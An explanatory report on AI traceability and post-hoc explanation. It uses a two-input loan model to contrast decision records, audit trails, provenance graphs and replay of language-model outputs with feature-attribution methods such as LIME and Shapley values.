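# Explainability modules and the traceability of AI decisions: what post-hoc explanation can and cannot show

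## What is the difference between tracing an AI system and explaining its output?

An explainability module is the component of an AI system that computes, stores and presents explanations of a model's outputs. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how people built, changed and ran a system, and who was responsible. Interest in both grew because many machine-learning models have too many parts for anyone to read, even the engineers who trained them, yet somebody has to answer for the results. The OECD (2024) asks those who develop and run AI systems to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse the outputs. Traces and explanations rest on different evidence, and an organisation can have either without the other, although policy documents often include both requirements and some writers use the two terms interchangeably.

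Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a model that takes two facts about an applicant, income (adequate or low) and debt (low or high), and returns a refusal score. The lender refuses the loan if the score is 0.50 or above.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.80 |

An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 0.80. The lender turns her down, and she asks why.

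### What she might be asking

She may want to know what happened when the lender processed her application. What did the model receive as her income and debt? Which version of the model was running, was the cut-off really 0.50 that day, and did a member of staff look at the result? Suppose a clerk had entered her debt as high when her form said low. The correct score would then have been 0.30 and she would have had her loan. No study of the model could bring that mistake to light, because the model handled the wrong input just as it handles every input of that kind. What would bring it to light is a decision record, meaning whatever the lender keeps about one output: the input, the model version, the settings, any intermediate steps, the result and any human action. If the lender has also kept the model version itself, it can attempt a replay, running that version on the recorded input to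 see whether 0.80 comes back. (How much an audit trail must hold before a replay is possible is a subject of its own.)

Or she may want to know how the score depends on her circumstances, which the table shows in full for this model. With an adequate income she would have scored 0.40, and with low debt 0.30, so either change alone would have got her the loan. Starting from the best case of 0.10, low income alone adds 0.20 and high debt alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.70, more than the sum of their separate effects. "Your debt was too high" is a poor answer to give her, since an applicant with the same debt and an adequate income is accepted.

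Her decision record, however complete, cannot show how the model's output depends on its inputs, because it contains only one of the table's four cells. The lender could fill in the other three from other people's applications, but only because there are so few. A model with fifty yes-or-no inputs has more than a quadrillion possible combinations, far more than any archive of past cases could cover. To find out how the output depends on the inputs, someone has to read the model, where its form allows that, or run it on inputs that nobody submitted.

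The lender's model could have come to produce these four scores in several ways. Perhaps past borrowers with low incomes and high debts often failed to repay. Perhaps the training data held only a handful of such borrowers and the 0.80 is an accident of the sample, or perhaps last year's version gave 0.45 and an update pushed the score over the line. The table would look the same in every case, so an investigator needs the development record to tell them apart. This record covers data, code, training runs, tests, approvals and model versions. Even a good record leaves some things to be inferred. It may show that the training data included loans from a recession, but to find out whether those loans produced the 0.80, someone would have to retrain the model without them or estimate their contribution in some other way.

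The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws these distinctions differently. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework that the agency is now revising, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. NIST puts the history of development under transparency, along with design decisions and training data, so a developer's reasons for arriving at a particular model belong there rather than under "why". Separating what happened in a run, what the output depended on and how the system was developed matters more than the labels, because each needs its own evidence.

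### Lifecycle and model version

An AI system's lifecycle runs from data collection through training, testing, release, operation and updates to retirement. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* groups these stages under the headings discover, operate and retire, and adds that a team can go back and change the requirements in response to feedback after deployment. Most systems therefore go through a series of model versions, each a fixed state of the model with its own learned values.

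Suppose the lender retrains its model in June, the score for low income and high debt drops to 0.45, and the refused applicant complains in July. If the explainability module now runs on the current model, it will explain an acceptance or describe the workings of a model that never handled her application. An explanation that doesn't identify the model version is nearly useless in a dispute. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for explanations, distinguishes generating an explanation for one prediction from maintaining the ability to explain all of a system's decisions over time. It blames confusion between the two for most failures of AI governance in production, but this is a large claim, and the paper also proposes the remedy. Even without that claim, a lender that can explain a score today may be unable to explain one from March.

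### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local explanation concerns one output. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), a proposal for Britain's health service, makes this distinction. In it, global explanations help to find hazards and biases in a model, and local ones help to check individual cases. In the loan example, the full table is a global explanation. "With an adequate income you would have scored 0.40" is a local one, and it holds only for applicants with high debt.

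The table is itself the model, so anyone who can read it can see exactly how the score depends on income and debt. A model that serves as its own explanation in this way is called interpretable. Short rule lists and points scores are more realistic examples. *What is explainable AI?*, an introduction by the software company Red Hat, contrasts a single decision tree, which a person can follow like a flow chart, with a random forest, in which hundreds of such trees vote on the result and nobody can follow the logic of them all.

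For models that are not interpretable, people use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method computes an account of an output after training. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may be wrong about it, however the method computes its numbers.

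A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model's output depended on, while a plausible one convinces people. Suppose a lender's letter tells an applicant that she was refused a loan because she has missed payments in the past. She may well accept this, since lenders often refuse loans for that reason, but if the model has no input for missed payments, the explanation is false. Now suppose another lender's model gives higher scores to applications that arrive on a Tuesday. A faithful explanation would mention Tuesdays, which would sound absurd but be very useful to anyone trying to understand the model. A reader's sense that an explanation is reasonable is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, because it may seem reasonable only because it is familiar.

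### A disputed word

Writers on AI disagree about how much "traceability" covers. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) gives the broadest account, drawing its requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world. Kroll takes traceability to mean establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. This requires both records of the system's construction and mechanical operation and people who understand them, because the aim is accountability, and a regulator who cannot interpret the logs cannot hold anyone to account.

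*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) sharply distinguishes explainability from traceability. Explainability concerns whether and how people can interpret a model's decisions, while traceability concerns whether anyone can reconstruct how data was used in the pipeline that produced the model. Several established methods estimate how much a given training example contributed to a prediction. Chen and colleagues classify these estimates as retrospective explanations, not traces, because the methods compute them outside the training process, attach little information about when or where an example had its effect, and leave no sign if somebody later alters or omits a result.

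Their own system blurs the distinction between tracing and explaining a little, because it records explanations. It computes contribution scores at saved points during training and writes them to a log protected by cryptographic fingerprints, so that any later change can be detected. The log can prove that a score is the one the software wrote at the time, but not that the score correctly estimated the example's influence. Someone still has to check whether the stored explanation is faithful.

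Practitioners often use "traceability" to describe explanation methods. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* lists traceability as a technique of explainable AI, with DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method for neural networks, as its example. Gigiu uses the word to mean being able to work out how a model arrived at a given output and which features influenced it, and he suggests doing this with SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation methods. He also wants clinical safety officers to treat the results as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside other tests. That is sensible advice about feature attribution, which only approximates how a model reached its output. Using "traceability" for both attribution and logging hides the fact that a log entry giving the model version is not an approximation, although it may be missing or false.

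*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, makes a better argument for joining the two. It treats traceability and comprehensibility as a single dimension because knowing what a system does and being able to explain it require the same organisational competence. One interviewee described colleagues who copied AI-generated content into their work with no record of its origin or history. An organisation that works this way probably also struggles to explain what its systems do. But although both depend on good management, one cannot replace the other as evidence, and published documentation can include one without the other. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the summary documents that developers publish about their models, and treated explainability and traceability as separate requirements. The cards reported such things as training settings and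 fine-tuning, but none contained any information on explainability.

"Explanation" is also a broad term. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists six types. One of them, the responsibility explanation, tells people who took part in developing and managing the system and whom to contact for a human review. Most of that information comes from a development record. The page is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

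This report uses "traceability" in a record-based sense, close to that of *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which links outcomes back to design choices, data use and responsible parties. This sense is wider than Chen and colleagues' definition, since it includes approvals and the people behind them, and narrower than Kroll's. Kroll's "why" covers both how developers arrived at a model, which this report treats as traceability, and how an output depends on its input, which it treats as explanation. Separating the two has a drawback, because Kroll is right that records serve accountability only if people can understand them. The broad usage has a greater drawback, because it would let a lender attach a chart of feature attributions to every refusal and call its system traceable without having kept the inputs or the model versions.

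### Tracing is not justifying

Suppose now that the lender has everything. The decision record is complete, a replay returns 0.80, the table is on the desk and the development record shows a careful training process on good data. Was it right to refuse the loan? The applicant could accept all of this evidence and still object that two facts are too few to judge a person on, or that a cut-off of 0.50 turns away too many people who would have repaid. Her objection appeals to a standard for what lenders owe applicants, and no log or attribution contains such a standard. (What the law obliges the lender to tell her is a further question again.)

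The ICO's guidance can obscure this, since it gives the primary aim of explaining an AI decision as justifying the result to the person it affects. According to the Alan Turing Institute, that justification requires showing that both the decision and the process behind it are sustainable, safe, fair and driven by responsibly managed data. NIST is more cautious and notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, a 2022 proposal, defines traceability as documenting every stage of a system's life and places the justifiability of outcomes under a separate heading, auditability.

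*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on software delivery, offers a stricter test. Provenance is about where a thing came from, traceability is about how things relate to one another, and justifiability is about whether the evidence available at the time warranted releasing a system. Azarang observes that only the question of justifiability can be answered "no". The test covers the decision to release a model, though, not the model's effects on people. The lender's model could pass it, with every approval in order and every test result tied to the right version, and the refusal might still be unfair.

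Records and explanations are stronger evidence against a decision's justification than for it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) notes that a traceable process of writing with AI can still produce poor text, but that the trace lets others contest the process. The same applies to the loan. If the decision record shows that a clerk entered the wrong debt, the lender's justification for refusing fails, however good the model is. It is nearly as weak if a faithful explanation shows that the score relied on something the lender had promised to ignore. A clean record and an unobjectionable explanation remove these objections, but the lender must still argue that refusing people in the applicant's position is reasonable.

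## Which records are needed to reconstruct how an output was produced?

The lender's decision record can be short because its model applies one cut-off to only two facts. A system built on a language model has many more parts, and staff can change most of them without touching the model. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian describe an imagined bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank takes a supplier's model, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts, connects it to a catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and releases it to some customers. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. The bank has to find out which model version, instructions and settings were in use at the time of the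 recommendation, and who had approved them. According to the paper, many organisations scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

### From training data to monitoring

Their remedy is an audit trail, a chronological record of technical events and human decisions in which later tampering can be detected. It begins with the training data. Whoever trains a model should record where each part of the data came from, how they collected it, which licence covers it, and how they filtered and deduplicated it. Each resulting dataset needs a version number, and the trail should link that version to the training run that used it, the code version and the training settings. The lender would need these entries to retrain its model without the recession loans.

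Most organisations that use a language model did not train it. Their choice of model is worth recording because they inherit its limitations and its supplier's terms. The record should include the release identifier, the licence, the intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible. It should also state whether the organisation downloaded the model or uses it through the supplier's servers, because this largely determines whether replay will be possible.

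The organisation then adapts the model. It may train it further or change only the standing instructions in the prompt, the documents it can search, the tools it can call and the safety filters. Ojewale and colleagues want version numbers for all of these, since editing a prompt can change the assistant's answers just as a new model can. Evaluation entries should show which tests staff ran, on which data, and which weaknesses they knew about when they approved the release.

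Engineering logs often leave out human decisions, so the framework records them as separate entries. An approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A waiver lets someone depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that the licences are in order. Each entry names the person who decided, the reasons, the versions it covers and any conditions. If the mortgage assistant went live before testing finished, the waiver shows who accepted that risk.

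Deployment records link each approved version to the service it ran in and list its settings, its dates, the users who could access it and the staff who could change it. A reviewer can use them to tell whether a disputed answer came from a limited trial or a general release. Monitoring records include the results of recurring checks, along with any complaints and incidents, who examined each one, what evidence they consulted and what they did about it. The record of every update should link to the version it replaced and give the reason for the change.

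### What to keep about one output

A decision record covers a single use of the system. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) sets a minimum for any process in which a model's output determines the next step: the model version, the input, the rule or threshold the system applied, and the branch it took. Alnasir points out that a log showing task B after task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. The lender can meet this minimum with a few fields, but the bank needs more.

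| | Loan model | Mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income and debt as the model received them, with the form they came from | The customer's message, the earlier conversation, the prompt template and its version |
| Material fetched during the run | None | Text of the retrieved documents; each tool call and what it returned |
| Model | Version | Version, supplier, and the software that splits text into tokens |
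| Settings | Cut-off of 0.50 | Decoding settings, random seed |
| Computing environment | Software version | Software version, type of processor |
| Raw result | 0.80 | The response before any filter or edit |
| What happened next | Refusal, and any override by staff | Filters applied, human edits, the text the customer received |

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the decoding settings control how the system picks one.

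Several of these fields are easy to overlook. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt preprocessing and output filtering as grey zones because not all systems include them. If a filter deleted a sentence warning the customer about the mortgage, and the bank kept only the final text, investigators would blame the model for the omission. The text of retrieved documents matters too, because a link to the bank's catalogue will lead to today's rates, while the dispute is about the rates the assistant retrieved in spring.

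Complete records also contain a lot of personal information. Ojewale and colleagues therefore favour metadata over raw text, and their sample software stores a hash of each request and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. With hashes alone, the bank could confirm that a transcript supplied by the customer is genuine, but it could not recover a lost transcript or replay the conversation. The framework allows for pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls, and the bank can replay the conversation only while it keeps those logs.

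### Linking the records

Even good records are hard to use if nobody can tell which documents went into which answer. A provenance graph stores these connections. The usual vocabulary for such a graph is W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) summarises and extends. PROV's three basic classes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for activities). In the loan case, the application and the score are entities, the scoring run is an activity, and the lender's scoring service is an agent. Labelled links record that the run *used* the application, the score *was generated by* the run, and the run *was associated with* the service. An investigator can follow the links backwards from a score to the clerk who typed in the debt, or forwards from the clerk's mistake to everything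 it affected.

PROV-AGENT adapts this scheme to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and calls tools. It records each model call as an activity linked to the prompt, the response and the model's name, provider and settings, and it links each tool use to the model calls that informed it. Souza's team applied the scheme to a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. After every layer, a language model compares simulated results and decides how to print the next one. Because it takes its earlier decisions into account, one bad decision can affect many layers, and engineers would want to trace it back to the prompt or sensor reading that caused it. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the test shows that a graph can represent such a process, but not how well it would work on a running printer.

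Links of this kind record that something happened, regardless of the content involved. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV covers use, generation and derivation well but has no direct way to express that a document supports or contradicts a claim, because that requires comparing the two. In the bank's graph, a link would show that the assistant retrieved the eligibility rules before it answered, but not whether the answer followed them.

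### When several organisations hold the records

The bank may not hold all the records. Its supplier has the training records, a cloud company may have the server logs, and the rates may come from another firm. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose applying provenance methods to the whole chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, across every organisation involved. They say people usually lose track of data once it passes between companies, or even between two pieces of software.

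Suppliers have commercial and legal reasons not to hand over their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier instead publish a signed pointer, which is a reference to an entry in its own log with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hash of the model file. In a dispute, an auditor can check that the entry the supplier produces matches the pointer. This works only if the supplier has kept the entry and agrees, or is obliged, to disclose it.

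Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that agents make the problem worse. An agent may combine add-ons from several developers and break a rule that no single add-on would have broken, even though each add-on passed its own safety review. They argue that existing records, organised component by component, are too coarse to assign responsibility for such a failure. Their case is good, but they overstate it by calling explicit provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility. A contract can make the bank answerable for its assistant whoever caused the fault, although the bank would still need the records to correct the fault or recover its losses.

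### Detecting later edits

A record that an organisation can quietly rewrite is poor evidence in a dispute with that organisation. The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues guards against this with a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n−1)*

SHA-256 is a standard public function that gives an entirely different result if a single character of its input changes. Suppose the lender's log has three entries: a clerk enters the debt as high, the model returns 0.80, and the lender refuses the loan.

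1. The software hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting word and stores the result beside it.
2. It hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and the third entry together with the second hash.
3. Later, somebody changes "high" to "low" in the first entry.
4. An auditor recomputes the hashes in order. The first no longer matches the stored one, and the checking software reports where the mismatch begins.
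5. If the culprit has replaced the first hash as well, the mismatch moves to the second entry, whose stored hash depends on the old one.

Anyone who controls the whole file can hide an edit by recomputing every later hash. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still consistent. The paper claims that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor has the latest hash from a source that the organisation cannot alter. The framework provides for this with digital signatures for each writer and deposits at an outside timestamping service. If the lender deposits its latest hash with an outsider every evening, it can rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit without detection.

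A Merkle tree offers the same protection and suits large logs. The software hashes each entry separately, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single root hash remains. Any edit changes the root. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the lender discloses that entry and the twenty or so hashes needed to recompute the root, and other applicants' entries stay private. With a chain, the lender would also have to disclose every entry made after that one.

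Neither structure can reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false when written. If a clerk misreads a form and types "high" instead of "low", the chain will preserve the mistake. If an engineer changes a prompt through a route with no logging, the chain will also stay intact. Only evidence from outside the log can expose these failures, such as the original form for the clerk's mistake or a replay that gives an unexpected answer for the engineer's change.

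### Why replay fails

For the lender's model, replay is a strict test. If any score other than 0.80 comes back, the lender has identified the wrong version or somebody has changed the record. (The misread form would pass, because the replay repeats the wrong input.)

The test requires everything that shaped the result. Besides source code, Alnasir lists the model's architecture and learned values, the data preparation steps, the definitions of the input features, random seeds and the numerical behaviour of the hardware. An organisation that archived only the model file may be unable to run it, or may run it on inputs prepared differently.

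When the model is hosted, the bank never has the model file. The supplier may patch or retrain the model after deployment, and once it withdraws the old version, the bank can no longer run that version. The stored prompt and response would still show what the assistant wrote, so the raw response is the most valuable field in a record about a hosted model.

Even with the right model, prompt and settings, a language model may return a different text. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation that remains at temperature 0 to changes in the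 number of other people using the server.

Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The lab multiplied the same row of numbers once alone and once in a batch of 2,048, and the results differed by as much as 1,669. Intermediate sums in this test reach about a billion, so the error is proportionally small. When the lab repeated another multiplication 1,000 times with nothing changed, the results were identical. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. An exact replay on an ordinary server would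 therefore also require a record of the other customers' requests.

The lab solves this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size. Willison (2025) reports that the accompanying code ran Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, deterministically. According to a second-hand summary on OpenAI's community forum, also headed *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the modified system produced the same completion every time, and a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore make its outputs reproducible if it accepts slower generation. It has to turn on the deterministic mode in advance, because switching after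 a complaint may not reproduce an answer that the ordinary mode gave.

Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that outputs diverge with hardware, software and numerical precision as well as batch size. They propose doing the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers even where the model's values are stored in 16 bits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities of individual tokens on different processors and at different batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Replay is thus least dependable where the model was close to undecided, and a decision record that includes token probabilities would identify those places.

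*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, cites research by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. A single replay that fails to match is therefore weak evidence against a language model's decision record. The bank would learn more by running the prompt a hundred times. If the assistant recommends the unsuitable mortgage in sixty of those runs, the record is credible, but the assistant's advice is inconsistent.

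### Tracing X's recommender

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tried to trace a real system from outside. The social network X has published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in the finished timeline back to the components that supplied it. They checked that the published pipeline reaches each component and noted every point where the code depended on something X had not released.

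They found 13 such dead ends, many of them at the most consequential steps. The code fully shows a rule that drops posts older than 48 hours, but the models that score each post are external services, and the code contains only the calls to them. To rank posts, the system adds up predicted likes, replies and other reactions, using 30 weights that are all set to 0.0 in the published code. X sets the real values elsewhere, so a reader can see that replies may count but not how much.

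The release also contains leftovers from 2023. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to parameters that the current code does not define, but they could not identify any live pipeline that uses them. Without that check, the audit would have reported the references as further dead ends, even though they belong to code that no longer runs. A deployment record would have shown immediately which code was in use.

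X's system can also use the company's language model, Grok, to label posts, for instance as spam. When X enables this feature, the system stores each label for later use. An auditor who runs Grok again on the same post may get a different label, even if X has published Grok's prompts and learned values, so reconstructing the old decision requires the stored label.

The findings apply to the published code. Bekavac and Mayer could not confirm what code X runs, and they did not analyse a rewritten version that X published in January 2026. X's internal records may be complete, in which case the 13 dead ends are gaps in what it has disclosed.

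### Recording decisions by design

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for machines such as warehouse robots that builds record-keeping into the system from the start. It is unrelated to the governance proposal of the same name. At each decision the robot logs what its sensors detected, what it inferred, which action it chose, which alternatives it considered and what would have changed the choice. In one example the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log records that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 decisions could be reconstructed, meaning that the log contained the action, the alternatives and the rationale.

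This is weak evidence. All 500 decisions were simulated, and Temel chose how often parts of the simulation would fail. The simulation cut off 2% of rationales and lost 2.5% of the alternative conditions, which together would leave about 4.5% of entries incomplete. The paper counts 23 incomplete records in 500, or 4.6%, which makes the success rate 95.4%, not 98.1%. Whichever figure is right, it mostly reflects the failure rates Temel chose. Temel also estimated the much lower scores for SHAP and LIME without running either method. No investigator tried to use the logs.

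By the paper's estimate, a fleet of 100,000 robots, each making ten decisions a second, would produce more than 30 petabytes of records in six months, which is how long Temel says EU law requires them to be kept. Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions. If a fault came to light a week later in an unflagged decision, investigators would have only a summary.

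### Which facts mattered

In the mortgage dispute, a complete record would let the bank prove that a particular model version produced the recommendation from a particular prompt. It would not show which facts mattered, because the provenance graph links everything in the prompt to the recommendation in the same way. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

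Hu and colleagues define how much an organisation behind a system causally contributed to a harm. Its contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability had that organisation's decisions been removed or neutralised. They call this a theoretical anchor, since nobody observes the second situation and investigators can only approximate it. The same problem arises for a fact in a prompt, such as the customer's age, because the bank's log contains no run of the same prompt with a different age.

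## How does an explainability module compute an explanation?

If the bank still has the model version and the settings, it can make the missing run with a different age in the customer's prompt. Most explainability modules similarly run the model on altered copies of an input, then calculate from the results how the output depends on each part. The lender's four-cell table doesn't need such a module, but it is useful for trying out the methods because a reader can check every number against it.

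### The module beside the model

The module is separate software that does not change the model's output. In the lender's case, it would receive an application, the score and the model version. It would make altered copies of the application, send them to the model, and combine the resulting scores. Other software may then turn the result into a chart for the lender's staff or a sentence in a letter.

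Different methods need different levels of access to the model. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP need only its outputs, so the bank could use them on a model it reaches through a supplier's servers. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, needs gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. To compute them, the module has to work back through the network's calculations, so the bank would need the model file or a supplier willing to do the computation. A fast version of SHAP for decision trees needs the trees themselves.

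The module returns either a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. The module computes an attribution against a baseline, which is either a reference input or background data. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a value such as "High debt: +0.40". Here the baseline is an applicant with an adequate income and low debt, who scores 0.10, and another baseline could give different numbers.

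### LIME

A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
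3. Run the model on every copy and note the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each part. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, with *f* for the model, *g* for the simple model and *z* for an altered copy, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

*Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

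The weight *π(z)* equals exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. The term *Ω(g)* penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words the explanation may use.

For the refused applicant, the two parts are her low income and her high debt, and removing a part means putting the baseline's value in its place. There are only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best fit is

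*score ≈ 0.05 + 0.30 (if income is low) + 0.40 (if debt is high)*

This formula gives 0.75 for the applicant, whose real score is 0.80, and it is also off by 0.05 in the other three cells. No formula of this kind can match the table, because such a formula cannot express the extra effect of the combination.

Weighting the inputs by closeness moves the error away from her application. Suppose her own application has a weight of 1, the two copies with one change have ½, and the copy with both changes has ¼. The coefficients become roughly 0.33 and 0.43, and the fit now gives her 0.78. It gives the baseline applicant 0.01, further from the true 0.10 than before, but LIME is not designed to be accurate for distant inputs.

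LIME therefore shows which parts of an input raise or lower the output, according to the best simple approximation of the model near that input. The explanation is only as good as the approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the module can measure how well the simple model fits the altered copies and show the user that figure. Without it, readers lack the main thing they need to judge the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that the choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why, because the tone is in every patch.

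The computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain an output of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one output of Inception, an image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. Both times date from 2016, so their ratio is more useful than the times themselves.

Ribeiro and colleagues claim that such explanations help people decide whether to trust a model. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back for testing, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The example is persuasive because this count, which doesn't depend on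 LIME, confirmed the suspicion raised by LIME's explanation.

### Shapley values

In the loan table, low income and high debt together add 0.70 to the baseline score, but part of that increase comes from their combination, so dividing it between them requires a rule. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley gave a general rule for dividing what a group of players earns jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his rule to model outputs under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and published an open-source library, shap.

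The module starts from the baseline applicant and switches her facts to those of the refused applicant one at a time, recording how much each switch adds to the model's output. It then repeats this in the other order and averages the two amounts for each fact.

| Order of switching | Low income adds | High debt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.70 |
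| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value of income is 0.30 and that of debt is 0.40. For *d* features, the value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *|S|* is the number of features in *S*. *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is ½.

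The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the applicant's 0.80 and the baseline's 0.10. This property, that the attributions sum to the output's difference from the baseline, is called completeness, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms. They also require that a feature missing from the input have an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

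The proof, which is the main argument for SHAP, shows that anyone who wants a sum with these properties must use Shapley's rule. It does not show that a sum is a good way to describe the model. In the loan case, the table shows that with an adequate income the applicant would have scored 0.40 and received her loan. Subtracting income's contribution of 0.30 from her score of 0.80 instead gives 0.50, at which the lender would still have refused her. The subtraction gives the wrong score because 0.30 is an average over two orders, and only one of them describes a change to her own application.

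Shapley values thus divide the difference between this output and the baseline among the features. They do not give the effect of changing one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for inferring such effects, SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing on moderately rich classes of model. They find that repeatedly running the model on changed input can work better, as it does here.

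### What an absent feature means

The formula requires the model's output when only some of the features have the applicant's values. Most models cannot run with missing values, so the lender has to decide what to use for the other features. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this as often the most consequential decision in a Shapley calculation.

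The calculation above used the interventional approach, which fills each blank with the baseline's value whether or not the combination is realistic. When only the applicant's low income is known, this gives a score of 0.30. The conditional approach averages the scores of people who share the known facts. If nine in ten low-income applicants have high debt, the average score for low-income applicants is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. Most of the effect of high debt now counts towards low income, because the two usually occur together.

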